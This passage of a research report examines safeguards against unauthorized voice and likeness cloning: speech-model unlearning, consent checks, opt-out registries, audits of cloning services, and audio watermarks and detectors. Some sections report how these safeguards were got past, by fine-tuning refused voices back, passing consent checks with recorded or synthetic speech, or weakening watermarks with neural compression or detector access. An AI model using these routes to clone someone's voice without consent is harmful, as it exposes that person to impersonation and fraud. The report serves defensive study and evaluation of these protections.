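which removes any movement along those directions. Without this correction, the first two speakers drifted back to 0.334 and 0.397 by the third request. With it, all five speakers in the longest test stayed below 0.2, and the third request took 3.5 hours.

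Over the five requests, similarity for people who had not refused fell from 0.649 to 0.527, so the model lost some of its general ability to clone voices. Five requests is also very few. CORTIS deletes the recordings but keeps directions derived from them. Kim, Kang and colleagues reject a rival method partly because it keeps separate weights for each refused speaker, which also derive from that speaker's data.

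### After the weights are public

TruS, like CARE for image models, is not part of the weights, so anyone who runs F5-TTS can leave it out. Lertpetchpun and colleagues make the same objection, so their main methods only change the weights.

TGU's exceptions are part of the model's weights, so copies of the model keep them. Kim and colleagues varied one generation setting that a user could change, which controls how strongly the model follows its inputs. At every value they tried, the generated speech's similarity to refused speakers was at most 0.265, which is within the range for different people.

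Kim and colleagues also fine-tuned the unlearned model on recordings of the ten refused speakers. With 15 minutes of audio per person, similarity to those speakers rose to 0.735, above the original model's 0.708, while similarity to everybody else fell from 0.631 to 0.303. They conclude that the original model cannot be restored, because fine-tuning produces a system for ten particular voices. They add that an imitator with that much audio could get similar results from other speech models. Both points are fair, but neither helps the person who refused, because fine-tuning fully restored the refused voices and an imitator who wants one of them doesn't need the model to work for anyone else.

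With one minute of audio per person, similarity to the refused speakers stayed at 0.162. Kim and colleagues take this as a sign that someone with a short clip could not recover the voice. The evidence is thin because similarity for other speakers fell to 0.226 in the same run. The training had damaged cloning in general, so the result is little guide to what a better run would do. Kim and colleagues also did not report a test with LoRA, which worked on a few minutes of speech in Alania-2.

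The voices that returned in the tests of repeated requests may be more worrying, because the developer's own further training brought back the first speaker's voice without using any of that speaker's recordings. Fine-tuning an unlearned speech model on a company's own narrators might therefore restore refused voices by accident, as can happen with erased faces in image models. Nobody has shown this directly for speech, and ordinary fine-tuning may behave differently from a later round of unlearning, which has its own loss. Kim, Kang and colleagues call resistance to fine-tuning of released weights an important open problem. CORTIS protects earlier exceptions only while the person doing the training applies its correction.

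An imitator can also switch to a model that never had the exception, such as Qwen3-TTS. A refusal would hold among open-weight models only if every capable one had the same exception from its first release.

### People who sound like someone who refused

Making a model refuse one voice could also worsen its copies of similar voices. Kim and colleagues tested TGU for this using recordings of other speakers whose similarity to some recording of a refused speaker exceeded 0.40, which is higher than different people normally score. The original model copied these voices with a similarity of 0.637, TGU with 0.622 and SGU with only 0.411. Across all the other speakers, TGU's copies were very slightly better the more a voice resembled a refused one (a correlation of 0.14), whereas they would have been worse if TGU had confused similar voices with refused ones.

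This is encouraging for people who happen to sound like one of ten speakers whose voices the model refuses to reproduce. If the model refused thousands of voices, many more people would sound like someone on the list, and no one has tested a list nearly that long.

Precision also has a drawback for the person who refused, because a model that still copies similar voices can produce one that some listeners will take for theirs. Widening the exception would prevent this, but it would deny cloning to people who never refused, perhaps including some who rely on a synthetic version of their own voice to speak. Kim and colleagues acknowledge the conflict but do not propose how wide the exception should be.

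With TruS, the risk to similar voices depends on how the provider decides, before steering, whether a reference recording belongs to someone who refused. Lee and colleagues tested the steering on speakers whose status they already knew. Lertpetchpun and colleagues tried automatic matching with a recognition model's default cut-off of 0.86, replacing any reference that matched recordings of the one person who had refused. The filter replaced so many other people's recordings that similarity for them fell from 0.87 to 0.63, the same as for the person who had refused.

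## Opt-out registries and consent checks at hosted services

Lertpetchpun and colleagues' filter compared each reference recording with one refused speaker's voice. A hosted service can run the same kind of check on every request before its model generates anything. It is hard to determine whose voice or face a user has supplied and whether that person agreed.

### What a provider can check

The easiest check to run compares prompts with a list of names. It stops a user who types a listed actor's name but misses other spellings and indirect descriptions. It also fails when a user uploads a recording or photograph without naming anyone.

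The service can compute an embedding of the voice or face in an upload and compare it with stored embeddings of people who have refused consent. This works whatever the user names the file, but only for people whose embeddings the service holds. It can also miss a listed person or mistake someone else for them.

A spoken consent statement leaves it to the user to show that the speaker agreed. The service displays a sentence, and the person whose voice it will copy reads it aloud. Software checks that the recording s contains the right words, and that its voice matches the reference recording x:

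cos(E(s), E(x)) ≥ τ

E is a speaker encoder, and τ is the cut-off for accepting two recordings as the same person. If the sentence is new each time, no old interview will contain it. This check would have been an obstacle to cloning Eric Eiswert's voice, because he had no reason to read out such a sentence in a private conversation.

Comparing a spoken consent statement with the voice to be cloned can't distinguish a genuine statement from a synthetic one in the same voice, and even a genuine statement doesn't prove that the speaker understood what they were agreeing to. Requiring a spoken statement also excludes people who have lost their speech and want a synthetic version of their old voice.

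A live check requires the person to speak or appear on camera during the process, so an existing file isn't enough. This only helps if the software can distinguish a live person from a playback.

Providers can also scan what the model generates. A vague prompt with no name or upload to check can still produce a recognizable actor, but software can compare the generated face with those on a list. Like any matching, this can confuse people who look or sound alike.

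### Two audits of voice-cloning services

In March 2025, the US consumer organization Consumer Reports tested such checks at six companies: Descript, ElevenLabs, Lovo, PlayHT, Resemble AI and Speechify (*Do These 6 AI Voice Cloning Companies Do Enough to Prevent Misuse?*). According to Gradient Flow's *The Rise of Voice Cloning*, Consumer Reports tried to clone a staff member's voice from existing recordings, read the companies' privacy policies and sent them questions, which not all of them answered. Consumer Reports chose companies with different approaches to safety, so the results don't describe the whole market.

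ElevenLabs, Lovo, PlayHT and Speechify only asked users to confirm, by ticking a box or taking a similar step, that they had the right to clone the voice. Descript required a recorded consent statement, but Consumer Reports noted that synthetic speech could satisfy this requirement. OPB's *It's quick and easy to clone famous politicians' voices, despite safeguards* (2024) reports that researchers had already shown this in 2024 at Descript and two other companies. Resemble AI required live audio for a user's first clone. IT Brew (2025) reports that recorded speech got past this check, but the resulting clone was not "compelling".

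Summaries of the test differ on how many companies failed. Consumer Reports faulted four, while NBC Miami counted five whose safeguards were easy to bypass and described only Descript's as somewhat effective. The test used one person's voice and a few attempts, so it shows that unauthorized cloning was possible but not how many people each check would deter.

Accounts were also easy to open. Claburn reports that Speechify, Lovo, PlayHT and Descript required only a name and an email address. A custom clone cost $5 at ElevenLabs, $1 at Resemble AI and nothing at the other four. Consumer Reports recommended that companies collect credit card details and require a unique spoken statement for each clone. Card details can help investigators trace a user, but they don't deter everyone. Prosecutors say Dazhon Darien cloned Eiswert's voice through a paid account.

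A later audit looked at Speechify alone. The Consumer Federation of America's *Draft Complaint* (2026), which law students at UCLA prepared in July for US attorneys general and the Federal Trade Commission, describes tests of the company's free and paid products. By then Speechify displayed a script for the speaker to read, but the software did not check that the speaker had read it, and users could upload an existing audio file instead. They then ticked a box to say they had the right to use the voice.

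The testers cloned the voices of a private person and of a public figure who had not licensed his voice to Speechify. They used a recorded speech to clone Joe Biden's voice, then had the clone repeat the message of a robocall that had told voters to skip New Hampshire's 2024 primary. Speechify does license some of the voices it offers, including Snoop Dogg's and Gwyneth Paltrow's. The complaint is an advocacy group's accusation, not a regulator's finding, but a regulator could easily repeat the tests.

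### Blocked voices at ElevenLabs

ElevenLabs also keeps a list of "no-go" voices. *What are No-Go Voices?* describes it as a restriction on clones that approximate the voices of prominent public figures. In an update on elections, ElevenLabs says the list covers hundreds of candidates, officials, other political figures and celebrities, and that the company acts against users who try to generate these voices.

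When researchers tried to clone politicians' voices in the 2024 test that OPB reported, ElevenLabs blocked the American and British voices but not the continental European ones, including those of Emmanuel Macron and Ursula von der Leyen. The company may have extended the list since then, but it still decides who is prominent or risky enough to include, and a school principal is unlikely to qualify.

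ElevenLabs requires users of Professional Voice Cloning, its high-fidelity tool, to pass a technical verification. Consumer Reports only had to tick a box to make its clone, so this verification evidently did not cover all of the company's voice cloning in 2025.

### How false matches add up

A registry open to everyone could become much longer than a list of a few hundred famous people. Suppose an innocent upload has probability f of falsely matching any one entry. The probability that it does not match that entry is 1 − f. If errors are independent, the probability that it matches none of N entries is (1 − f)^N, so the probability of at least one false match is

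1 − (1 − f)^N

The table shows this probability for three values of f. The last value is the rate at which Alania-2, the Turkish speech system, mistook different people for each other in a small test.

| False-match rate per entry (f) | 100 entries | 1,000 entries | 10,000 entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.01% | 0.1% | 1% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1% | 9.5% | 63% |
| 0.45% | 36% | 99% | Almost 100% |

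A false-match rate of 1 in 10,000 would therefore work well for a list of 100 celebrities but would flag most innocent uploads if 10,000 people registered. In practice errors are not independent, because some people sound like many others. This makes the average rate of false flags lower than the formula suggests, but the service would flag the same people repeatedly.

The provider can reduce false matches by raising the cut-off τ. To keep the overall probability of a false match at about q, f must be roughly q/N, so a list 100 times as long requires a false-match rate 100 times lower. But a higher cut-off also misses more people who are on the list. In Kim and colleagues' comparison of genuine recordings, about a quarter of the pairs from the same speaker scored below 0.57, so a registry with that cut-off would miss about one in four recordings of people on its list. They compared only 100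 pairs of different speakers, too few to show whether even this cut-off would bring f down to one in a million.

Protective perturbations may cause further misses, because a registry might fail to recognize an altered recording of someone on its list.

If abuse is rare, most of the uploads that a registry flags will be innocent. For example, a service might receive 100,000 uploads, 100 of which are attempts to copy someone on a registry of 10,000 people. If its cut-off catches three-quarters of those attempts and each comparison has a one-in-a-million chance of a false match, the service will flag 75 real attempts and about 1,000 innocent uploads, so about 93 percent of its flags will be wrong.

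The service could ask for a spoken consent statement instead of refusing every flagged upload. Most people cloning their own voice could easily provide one. Software compares the statement with a single reference recording, so the risk of error doesn't grow with the size of the registry. But a provider that can run this check on flagged uploads can run it on every upload, and then has much less need for a registry.

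### Biometric data as the price of refusal

To recognize a voice or face, a registry needs a sample of it. People who opt out because they don't trust companies with their biometric data must therefore give that data to a company. The registry could keep embeddings and delete the original recordings, but an embedding still identifies its owner, and some cloning models can copy a voice from its embedding. Someone whose data leaks can't change their voice as they would a password.

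The registry also has to confirm who is enrolling. Otherwise, someone could register another person's face and block that person's own videos. YouTube requires a government-issued ID for its likeness detection, and TechRadar reports that creators have objected. Enrolment also involves a selfie video, according to Particle.news' *YouTube Expands AI Likeness Detection to All Adult Creators*.

A recorded consent statement exposes people to less risk than an opt-out registry because the service can delete the recording after the comparison, though it may want to keep it as evidence. People who never use the service don't have to give it anything.

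### YouTube's search for replicas

YouTube checks videos on its platform, so it can find replicas made with any model. Its likeness detection tool resembles Content ID, its system for finding copyrighted material. The tool looks for AI-generated or altered videos of an enrolled person's face and shows them to that person, who can ask YouTube to remove them.

YouTube launched its likeness detection tool in October 2025 for creators in its Partner Program, which shares revenue with them. MediaPost's *YouTube Rolls Out Likeness Detection To All Creators Over 18* reports that YouTube then extended it to all 4 million eligible members, followed by a pilot group of people in public life, the entertainment industry and finally all adult creators. YouTube's *Expanding likeness detection to the entertainment industry* announced in April 2026 that celebrities could use the tool without having a channel.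 Talent agencies, including Creative Artists Agency, had helped to refine it.

Macdonald (2026) reports in *YouTube adds voice to likeness detection as platform expands AI impersonation protections* that YouTube added voice matching in September 2026 to make its identification of faces more accurate. On 4 December, Diab (2026) announced in *How we're protecting and rewarding artists as AI changes music* that YouTube also detects AI-simulated singing voices. This matters for songs, which can imitate a singer without showing a face.

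YouTube has told creators that "detection does not guarantee removal". Staff review removal requests, and the rules allow parody. If a match is reported only to the enrolled person, a false match takes some of their time but does not affect the uploader. The number of false matches each person has to review is about the number of videos scanned multiplied by f, the chance that a video falsely matches that person. If f is one in a million, each person reviews about one false match per million videos, however many other people enrol.

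In 2026, YouTube began allowing likeness claims to block videos. *YouTube adds 4 dispute categories for AI likeness claims that block videos* (Rijo, 2026) reported in August that uploaders could dispute such a claim on four grounds. A blocked video does not add a strike to the uploader's account. Unlike a copyright owner using Content ID, the person depicted cannot take a share of the video's revenue instead of blocking it.

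The search covers new uploads, according to Rijo's *Likeness detection* (2026), so it may miss replicas already on the site. In its help pages, YouTube describes the tool as experimental and unavailable in some countries. People who don't enrol get no alerts, and the tool can't find copies on other sites.

### Sora's rules and the dispute with performers

OpenAI's video generator Sora 2 launched in September 2025 with a consent system for people's likenesses. According to OpenAI's *Launching Sora responsibly* (2025), users could record their face and voice as a "character", originally called a cameo, and decide who could use it. They could withdraw permission at any time and could see and delete any video containing their character, including other people's drafts. OpenAI also took measures to block depictions of public figures who had not created a character.

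OpenAI checked prompts, video frames and transcripts of the generated audio for prohibited content. A transcript records what a voice says but not whose voice it resembles, so transcripts alone could not reveal an imitation.

During its invitation-only launch, Sora reproduced the actor Bryan Cranston's voice and likeness in some videos, although he had not opted in. He alerted SAG-AFTRA, the US performers' union. Geek Therapy's *SAG-AFTRA, OpenAI, Bryan Cranston Collaborate to Ensure Voice and Likeness Protections* (2025) reproduces the joint statement that OpenAI, Cranston, the union and talent agencies issued on 20 October. OpenAI expressed regret, said it had strengthened its safeguards and promised to respond quickly to complaints.

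According to that statement, OpenAI had required people to opt in from the start. But Michigan Public (2025) reported that users could make videos of many celebrities and historical figures, including Princess Diana, John F. Kennedy and Malcolm X, without explicit consent. It also reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced an opt-in system for rights holders only after the release. These accounts may differ because OpenAI had an opt-in rule for living people but looser rules for the dead and for fictional characters. Even if so, its safeguards failed in Cranston's case.

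Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI paused videos of Martin Luther King Jr. after his daughter Bernice King objected to how they portrayed him. The law review article *Forgiveness Before Permission* criticizes this approach because individuals and estates have to search for misuse and then ask for its removal.

OpenAI initially planned an opt-out system for copyrighted characters. eWeek's *OpenAI’s Sora 2 Will Not Recreate Your Copyrighted Character* reported that the company would not accept a single request covering all of an artist's or studio's works, and that rights holders would have to report specific violations. A character's appearance may include an actor's face, so a loose rule for characters can allow users to reproduce a likeness that a stricter rule for people is meant to protect.

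OpenAI later relaxed its consent rules in one respect. From March 2026, users could turn uploaded photographs of real people into videos after attesting that those people had consented, according to OpenAI's *Creating with Sora safely* (2026). OpenAI applied stricter content rules to these videos than to videos of characters, but it relied on the user's word for consent, as the voice-cloning companies had done with their tick boxes.

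A day after OpenAI published that policy, Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026) reported that the company would close Sora to focus its staff and computing resources elsewhere. The app closed on 26 April, and OpenAI's *What to know about the Sora discontinuation* listed 24 September as the end of developers' access to the model. OpenAI said that it would delete users' Sora data after any final export period. The permissions people had set in Sora did not protect them on other services.

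### Registries that cover many services

A shared registry could spare people from repeating their refusal at every service. In June 2026, the actor Cate Blanchett and Eva Maydell, a member of the European Parliament, launched the Human Consent Registry, which is free and open to anyone (Stanciuc, 2026, *Actress Cate Blanchett launches a free registry tool*). The Human Consent Foundation, a nonprofit originally called RSL Media, runs the registry.

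The Human Consent Foundation's *Protect Human Creativity* describes a registry where people verify their identity and mark each use of their likeness or work as allowed, allowed with terms or prohibited. The registry turns these choices into signals that software can read. According to the foundation, AI systems and platforms then check the registry before using someone's likeness or work.

This depends on companies choosing to check. The foundation's list of supporters includes CAA, the Music Artists Coalition and actors such as Meryl Streep and Tom Hanks, but no AI developer. A service also has to know whom to look up. It can easily apply Blanchett's ban on voice cloning to a prompt that names her, but for an unnamed recording it must first recognize her voice, and voice matching makes errors.

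Several systems compete. In July 2026, Authentic Interactions (2026) launched the Digital Likeness Directive, an open standard for controlling AI recreations of people. If several standards survive, people may have to register with more than one, and services will have to check them all. Callandor, a Los Angeles company, runs a commercial registry that stores consent, licensing terms and biometric data. *AI Twin Laws Reshape Athlete Likeness Rights* (Blake, 2026) reports that the footballer Cristian Volpato licensed his digital replica through Callandor in 2026. The company acts as a licensing agent, so its registry mainly suits people whose likeness has commercial value.

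| System | Whom it covers | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| ElevenLabs' no-go voices | Public figures the company selects | In use, according to the company |
| Sora characters | Users who recorded their likeness | App closed in April |
| YouTube likeness detection | Adults who enrol | Live; singing voices added in December |
| Human Consent Registry | Anyone who registers | Open; no AI developer among its listed supporters |
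| Digital Likeness Directive | People who use the standard to state their wishes | Launched in July |
| Callandor's registry | People who license their likeness | In commercial use |

### Who does the work

An opt-out rule leaves most of the work to the person who might be copied. They must learn that a service exists, prove who they are, supply a sample of their voice or face, and look for copies that the service missed. The provider must compare every upload with a growing list of people who have opted out.

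Performers can pass some of this work to an agency or union, which most people don't have. Cranston had both, and his complaint led to a joint statement with OpenAI within weeks.

Under an opt-in rule, the user has to find the speaker and obtain a statement of consent, and the provider has to check it. This adds little effort for someone cloning their own voice, but it can prevent legitimate uses when the speaker is ill or dead. A provider could let relatives apply with documents, though staff would then have to judge who has the right to give consent.

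Hosted services have a commercial incentive to check less, because each extra step may drive away paying customers. In July 2026, after criticism of Meta's image generator, Muse, CAA called on the company to require "clear, documented consent" (Ray, 2026, *CAA Calls on Meta to Tighten Muse AI Likeness Protections*). Without such documentation, an opt-in policy can amount to a tick box, leaving the person copied to discover the misuse and complain.

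### When the model runs on a user's own machine

None of these checks binds someone who runs an open-weight model on their own computer. Such a user can also fine-tune the model on a person's recordings without the provider's knowledge, whereas a hosted service can require consent before it accepts recordings for fine-tuning.

Open-weight models also make consent checks at hosted services less reliable. A spoken statement is weaker evidence of consent when people can generate convincing speech in someone else's voice on their own computers. Providers can respond with better live checks, but they will have to keep improving them as the models improve.

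A platform that scans uploads, as YouTube does, can still detect a replica made on a home computer, but it can't check a cloned voice used in a phone call or a file sent privately to a victim's employer.

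## Watermarks and provenance labels on generated media

Providers can hide a watermark that software can detect in everything their models generate, including replicas that get past their consent checks. Because the watermark is part of the recording or picture, it can still be there when someone sends the file privately to a victim's employer.

When the fake recording of Eric Eiswert spread, a forensic analyst had to look for traces of AI generation. A watermark could have made it possible to identify the recording as AI-generated sooner, if the cloning website had used one and it had survived the added background noise. If the watermark had contained an account number, the website's operator could also have traced the clip to the account that made it.

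Neither kind of mark would have shown whether Eiswert consented. A service puts the same kind of mark on a replica that an actor has licensed as on an unauthorized one. An account number leads only to whatever record of consent the provider kept, and if the provider relied on a tick box, that record shows only that the user claimed to have consent.

Many models don't mark their output, so a recording without a mark may still be fake. Someone could also forge a mark on a genuine recording to discredit it.

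### Signed records of origin

C2PA, a standard from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, puts information about a file's origin in a signed record. Companies present these records to users as Content Credentials. In simplified form, the software that creates or edits a file computes

h = H(file) and σ = Sign(k, h, claims)

H turns the file into a short code that changes if the file does. The claims describe how the software made the file, and k is the signer's secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature σ, and the check fails if someone has changed the file or the claims.

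C2PA makes tampering with a provenance record evident, but people can still delete the whole record, according to TechInformed's *California AI Transparency Act becomes operative*. A watermark or a stored fingerprint of the media can help a tool find another copy of the deleted record.

A C2PA record could carry a consent claim. IPTC, a standards body for the news media, describes adding further metadata statements to these records. A voice actor could sign a statement of how her replica may be used and the date permission ends. The signature would show which key signed the statement and that nobody had changed the statement since. Somebody would still have to check that the key belonged to the person in the recording, as a consent registry does when it verifies identities.

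The deployed tools and legal requirements described below cover where media came from, but not whether the person depicted agreed. Adding a record of consent would raise a privacy problem, because it would probably name that person. California requires express consent before providers' verification tools display personal information, along with a warning that people can't retract it from copies already in circulation. A withdrawn permission could therefore remain in old files, so a tool would need to check elsewhere whether the permission was still valid.

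### How AudioSeal marks speech

AudioSeal is an audio watermark from researchers at Meta and Inria, a French research institute. San Roman, Fernandez and colleagues (2024), in *Proactive Detection of Voice Cloning with Localized Watermarking*, describe two networks that they train together. The generator takes a recording s and produces a quiet signal δ of the same length. The marked recording is

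s_w = s + δ

The detector scores each sample in a recording from 0 to 1, with high scores where it finds the watermark. Each second of audio has 16,000 samples.

Training uses one-second clips of speech and repeats four steps:

1. The generator computes δ and the software adds it to the clip.
2. The software picks five windows of a tenth of a second each. In each window it may restore the unmarked speech, insert silence, insert part of another recording or leave the clip alone. This teaches the detector to find where a mark starts and stops.
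3. It applies an edit such as filtering, added noise, echo or a change of speed. It chooses the edits that the detector handles badly more often than the others.
4. The detector examines marked and unmarked clips, and training adjusts both networks to reduce its errors and make the mark harder to hear.

The detection part of the loss is

L_loc = (1/T) Σ_t BCE(D(s′)_t, y_t)

where s′ is the clip that the detector receives, T is the number of points in it, and y_t is 1 if point t is marked and 0 if not. BCE, or binary cross-entropy, is a penalty that grows as the detector becomes more confident in a wrong answer.

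Several other terms keep the mark quiet. One compares the loudness of δ with that of the speech in each frequency band at each moment, and puts the most weight on places where the mark is loudest relative to the speech. The generator therefore learns to hide the mark under louder sounds. Silence-the-Mimic also relies on loud sounds masking quieter ones to hide its perturbations. In a listening test, marked recordings scored 77 out of 100 for quality, compared with 80 for the originals.

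To classify a whole recording, the software averages the detector's output and reports a mark if the average exceeds a threshold, 0.5 by default. A lower threshold finds more marked recordings but wrongly flags more unmarked ones. Averaging can also miss a short insertion, since even a perfect detector averages only 0.1 when one second of a ten-second clip is synthetic. AudioSeal can instead apply the threshold at every point, which reveals the altered second. In San Roman and colleagues' test of such clips, the overlap between the detected and true regions was 0.99 out of 1.

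### From a mark to an account

AudioSeal can also hide a 16-bit message, which allows 65,536 different identifiers. The detector reads each bit throughout the marked part of the recording and averages the results. The software then chooses the known identifier that differs from the decoded message in the fewest bits. A provider could assign an identifier to each version of its model or to each user.

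San Roman and colleagues tested whether software could detect a watermark in edited five-second clips and match it to the right identifier. With 10,000 possible identifiers, the software did both for 56 percent of the clips. Among the clips in which it detected a watermark, it matched the wrong identifier 12 percent of the time. If the identifiers were account numbers, those errors would point to the wrong customers, so a provider would need other evidence, such as its own logs, before accusing anyone.

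### Compression, editing and re-recording

San Roman and colleagues compared AudioSeal with WavMark, an earlier watermark, on 10,000 marked and 10,000 unmarked recordings. Each cell in the table gives the percentage of marked recordings the software detected, then the percentage of unmarked ones it wrongly flagged.

| Edit | AudioSeal | WavMark |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 / 0 | 100 / 0 |
| MP3 compression | 100 / 0 | 99 / 0 |
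| AAC compression | 100 / 0 | 100 / 0 |
| Echo | 100 / 0 | 89 / 3 |
| White noise | 86 / 4 | 54 / 54 |
| Faster playback | 99 / 0 | 1 / 0 |
| Loss of low frequencies | 82 / 60 | 100 / 0 |
| Loss of high frequencies | 99 / 0 | 100 / 100 |
| Neural compression | 98 / 1 | 52 / 50 |

These figures are somewhat optimistic because San Roman and colleagues chose the best threshold separately for each edit. A platform that receives a clip doesn't know how it was edited, so it has to use one threshold for everything. Even a false-alarm rate of one in 1,000 would wrongly flag about a million recordings a day on a platform that handles a billion.

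The weakest result in the table for MP3 or AAC is 99 percent, so ordinary uploads should have little effect on AudioSeal watermarks. A neural codec, a network that reduces speech to a compact code and then reconstructs it, is harder for a watermark to survive. It can discard details that listeners don't need, and the watermark is made of such details.

AudioSeal survived one round of neural compression in the 2024 test, but *Latent Audio Watermarking for Robustness to Neural Codec Resynthesis* (2026) reports that its detection rate fell to 11 percent after repeated rounds with the same codec. The study's new watermark, DeltaMark, was still detectable 89 percent of the time, but the message inside it had a recovery score of only 25 percent. Under the strongest compression in the study, DeltaMark's detection rate fell to 55 percent and its message recovery score to 4 percent. A heavily compressed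 clip may therefore still be recognizable as synthetic even when nobody can tell which account made it.

*NeuMark* (2026) also found that AudioSeal and WavMark held up well under ordinary edits but degraded severely under neural compression. Speed changes were hard for every method it tested, including its own. That seems to conflict with AudioSeal's 99 percent in the table, possibly because NeuMark's comparison includes recovery of the hidden message, while the table counts only detection of a mark.

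Developers can train watermarks to withstand codecs, but *Cross-Codec Robustness in Speech Watermarking* (2026) found that the choice of training codecs strongly affects how well a mark survives others. Training with two recent, highly efficient codecs gave promising results on codecs not used in training. New codecs could still defeat the marks in already published recordings, just as new cloning models can defeat old protective perturbations.

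Jin and colleagues cite earlier work on this problem, AudioMarkBench, a 2024 benchmark that tests audio watermarks against removal and forgery. Its developers also concluded that existing methods needed to be more robust.

Re-recording combines several edits and is harder for a watermark to survive. If someone plays a clip through a loudspeaker and records it on a phone, the room adds echo and noise, both devices filter the sound, and an app may then compress it. San Roman and colleagues' table covers most of these effects, but only one at a time, so it is weak evidence that a watermark would survive re-recording.

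Keeping the detector secret also makes a watermark harder to remove. When San Roman and colleagues gave a simulated attacker full access to the detector, the detection error rose by about 80 percent while the audio still sounded good. Attackers without that access had to damage the sound much more. The researchers recommend keeping the detector's weights private. A provider can still let the public check files on its servers, but it then has to watch for people who use the checker to test attempts at removal.

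### Google's SynthID

SynthID is Google's family of watermarks for images, video, audio and text. By May 2026, Google had used it on more than 100 billion images and videos and 60,000 years of audio, according to *Google expands AI content checks across Search & Chrome* (Tarre, 2026). At the time, Google was adding checks for the mark to its search engine and the Chrome browser.

People can also upload media to Google's Gemini app and ask whether Google's AI made it. The app accepts videos of up to 90 seconds and checks the sound and the picture separately. In an example from Google, it reports a watermark in the audio from 10 to 20 seconds into the video and none in the picture. This could help someone whose cloned voice has been added to real footage.

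Google's *Verify AI-generated images, videos, and audio* describes SynthID as a test for media from Google's own models. The app can also read Content Credentials, which cover other companies' tools and ordinary cameras. If neither check finds anything, the clip could still come from a model that doesn't mark its output.

Failing to find a watermark would be more informative if more companies used the same watermarking system. MagicShot's *SynthID AI Watermark Hits Google Search and Chrome at I/O 2026* (2026) reports that OpenAI, the Korean company Kakao and ElevenLabs have agreed to adopt SynthID. ElevenLabs' participation would matter most for cloned voices, because someone who received a suspicious recording could check for a mark without knowing which of these services made it.

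### When users hold the weights

AudioSeal adds a watermark to speech after another model has generated it. A hosted service can run both models on its own servers, so customers can't skip the watermarking. Someone who runs an open-weight speech model on their own computer can skip it, because the speech model's weights don't produce the watermark.

*Watermarking across Modalities for Content Tracing and Generative AI* (2025) contrasts this approach with watermarking during generation. Stable Signature, which Fernandez and colleagues introduced in 2023, does this for images by fine-tuning Stable Diffusion's decoder, the network that turns the compressed picture into the full image. Every image the decoder produces then contains a fixed message, so there is no separate marking step to leave out.

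A developer could give each business customer a decoder that embeds a different watermark message in its images, and later trace an image to that customer's copy. But in a public release, everyone downloads the same weights, so the message identifies the model but not the user.

Fine-tuning with DreamBooth or LoRA usually retrains the network that predicts noise and leaves the decoder, which adds the mark, unchanged, so someone who fine-tunes a marked model on photographs of one person would probably produce marked replicas. But anyone with the weights can change the decoder or replace it with an unmarked one, and Stable Diffusion's original decoders are already public. A mark in the weights is therefore mainly effective against users who don't know about it or don't try to remove it.

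### Marks that reveal training

People can watermark their own recordings before publishing them, then look for traces of the watermark in a model's output to find out whether it was trained on those recordings. The watermark doesn't prevent copying, and detection relies on the model learning the mark along with the speech and reproducing traces of it.

Even a faint trace can become strong evidence over many clips. Suppose a detector wrongly flags one unmarked clip in 1,000 as marked. In 1,000 clips from a model that never trained on marked recordings, it would flag about one. If the errors are independent, it would flag ten or more only about once in ten million such tests.

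*Latent Watermarking of Audio Generative Models* (2024), by some of AudioSeal's developers, measured how well a watermark passes from training data to a model's output. The researchers trained a generative model on watermarked audio and could detect the mark in its output with more than 75 percent accuracy, at a false-alarm rate of one in 1,000, even after further fine-tuning. Watermarking the training data may therefore be a way to build a watermark into an open-weight audio model.

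The result is less encouraging for an individual speaker, because the developers controlled the training data. One person's recordings might make up a few hours out of tens of thousands, which may be too little for the model to learn the mark. A speaker has a better chance of detecting fine-tuning on her voice alone, because every recording in the training set could carry her mark. Compression or cleaning before training might still remove the mark.

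A positive result would be evidence that a model trained on her recordings, not that anyone had used it to copy her voice.

### Detection without a mark

If a recording has no watermark, software has to look for flaws that distinguish synthetic speech from real speech. A detector gives each recording a score, and a cut-off τ determines which recordings it flags as synthetic. Let a(τ) be the share of genuine recordings that it wrongly flags, and b(τ) the share of clones that it misses. Raising the cut-off lowers a and raises b. The equal error rate is their shared value at the cut-off where

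a(τ) = b(τ)

A perfect detector has an equal error rate of 0 percent, and random guessing gives 50 percent.

In RVCBench, which also tested protective perturbations, Jin and colleagues ran nine detectors on 300 genuine recordings and 300 clones from each of 18 cloning models. Two hundred of the clones used robocall scripts. None of the detectors had been adapted to the cloning models. The table gives the median equal error rate across the nine detectors and the range for the middle half.

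| Cloning model | Median equal error rate | Middle half of detectors |
|---|---|---|
| OZSpeech | 0.67% | 0–1% |
| PlayDiffusion | 1.33% | 1–3.33% |
| IndexTTS | 15.33% | 12.67–26.67% |
| CosyVoice 2 | 34.00% | 30–41.33% |
| Spark-TTS | 36.33% | 30–42.33% |
| Qwen3-TTS | 41.33% | 28.67–46% |

The typical detector made about two errors in every 300 for OZSpeech and about 124 in every 300 for Qwen3-TTS, which is not much better than guessing. Qwen3-TTS was the hardest model to detect, and it is also one of the models for which reliable detection matters most, because its weights are open.

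A convincing likeness can still be easy to detect. PlayDiffusion's clones of clean recordings passed a speaker verifier more often than Spark-TTS's did, yet detectors caught them much more easily. Detectors seem to respond to something other than how closely a clone matches the speaker's voice.

San Roman and colleagues tested a detector trained to recognize speech generated by VoiceBox. It perfectly separated VoiceBox's output from ordinary recordings. They then passed genuine recordings through a vocoder, the network that produces the final sound in many speech models. In the hardest test, the detector flagged 19 percent of these recordings as synthetic and found only 68 percent of the VoiceBox clips. It had apparently learned to recognize the vocoder's traces. AudioSeal, a watermarking system, made no errors on the same material because it looks for a signal added deliberately.

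As with a registry, if clones are rare, most of the recordings a detector flags will be genuine. If 100 of 100,000 recordings are clones, a detector with an equal error rate of 0.67 percent would find about 99 of them but also flag about 670 genuine recordings. With an error rate of 41.33 percent, it would find 59 clones and flag more than 41,000 genuine recordings.

### Labels that the law requires

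Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of generative systems to mark synthetic audio, images, video and text so that software can recognize them. Deployers, the people and organizations that use these systems, must disclose deepfakes, which the European Commission describes as media that resemble existing people, objects, places or events and would falsely appear authentic.

A 2026 amendment to the Act postponed its rules for high-risk systems to December 2027, but the transparency duties still took effect on 2 August 2026 (Goodwin, *Not Delayed, Not Deferred*, 2026). An extension for providers of systems already on the market by then has now ended. It gave them until 2 December to add machine-readable marks, according to Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026).

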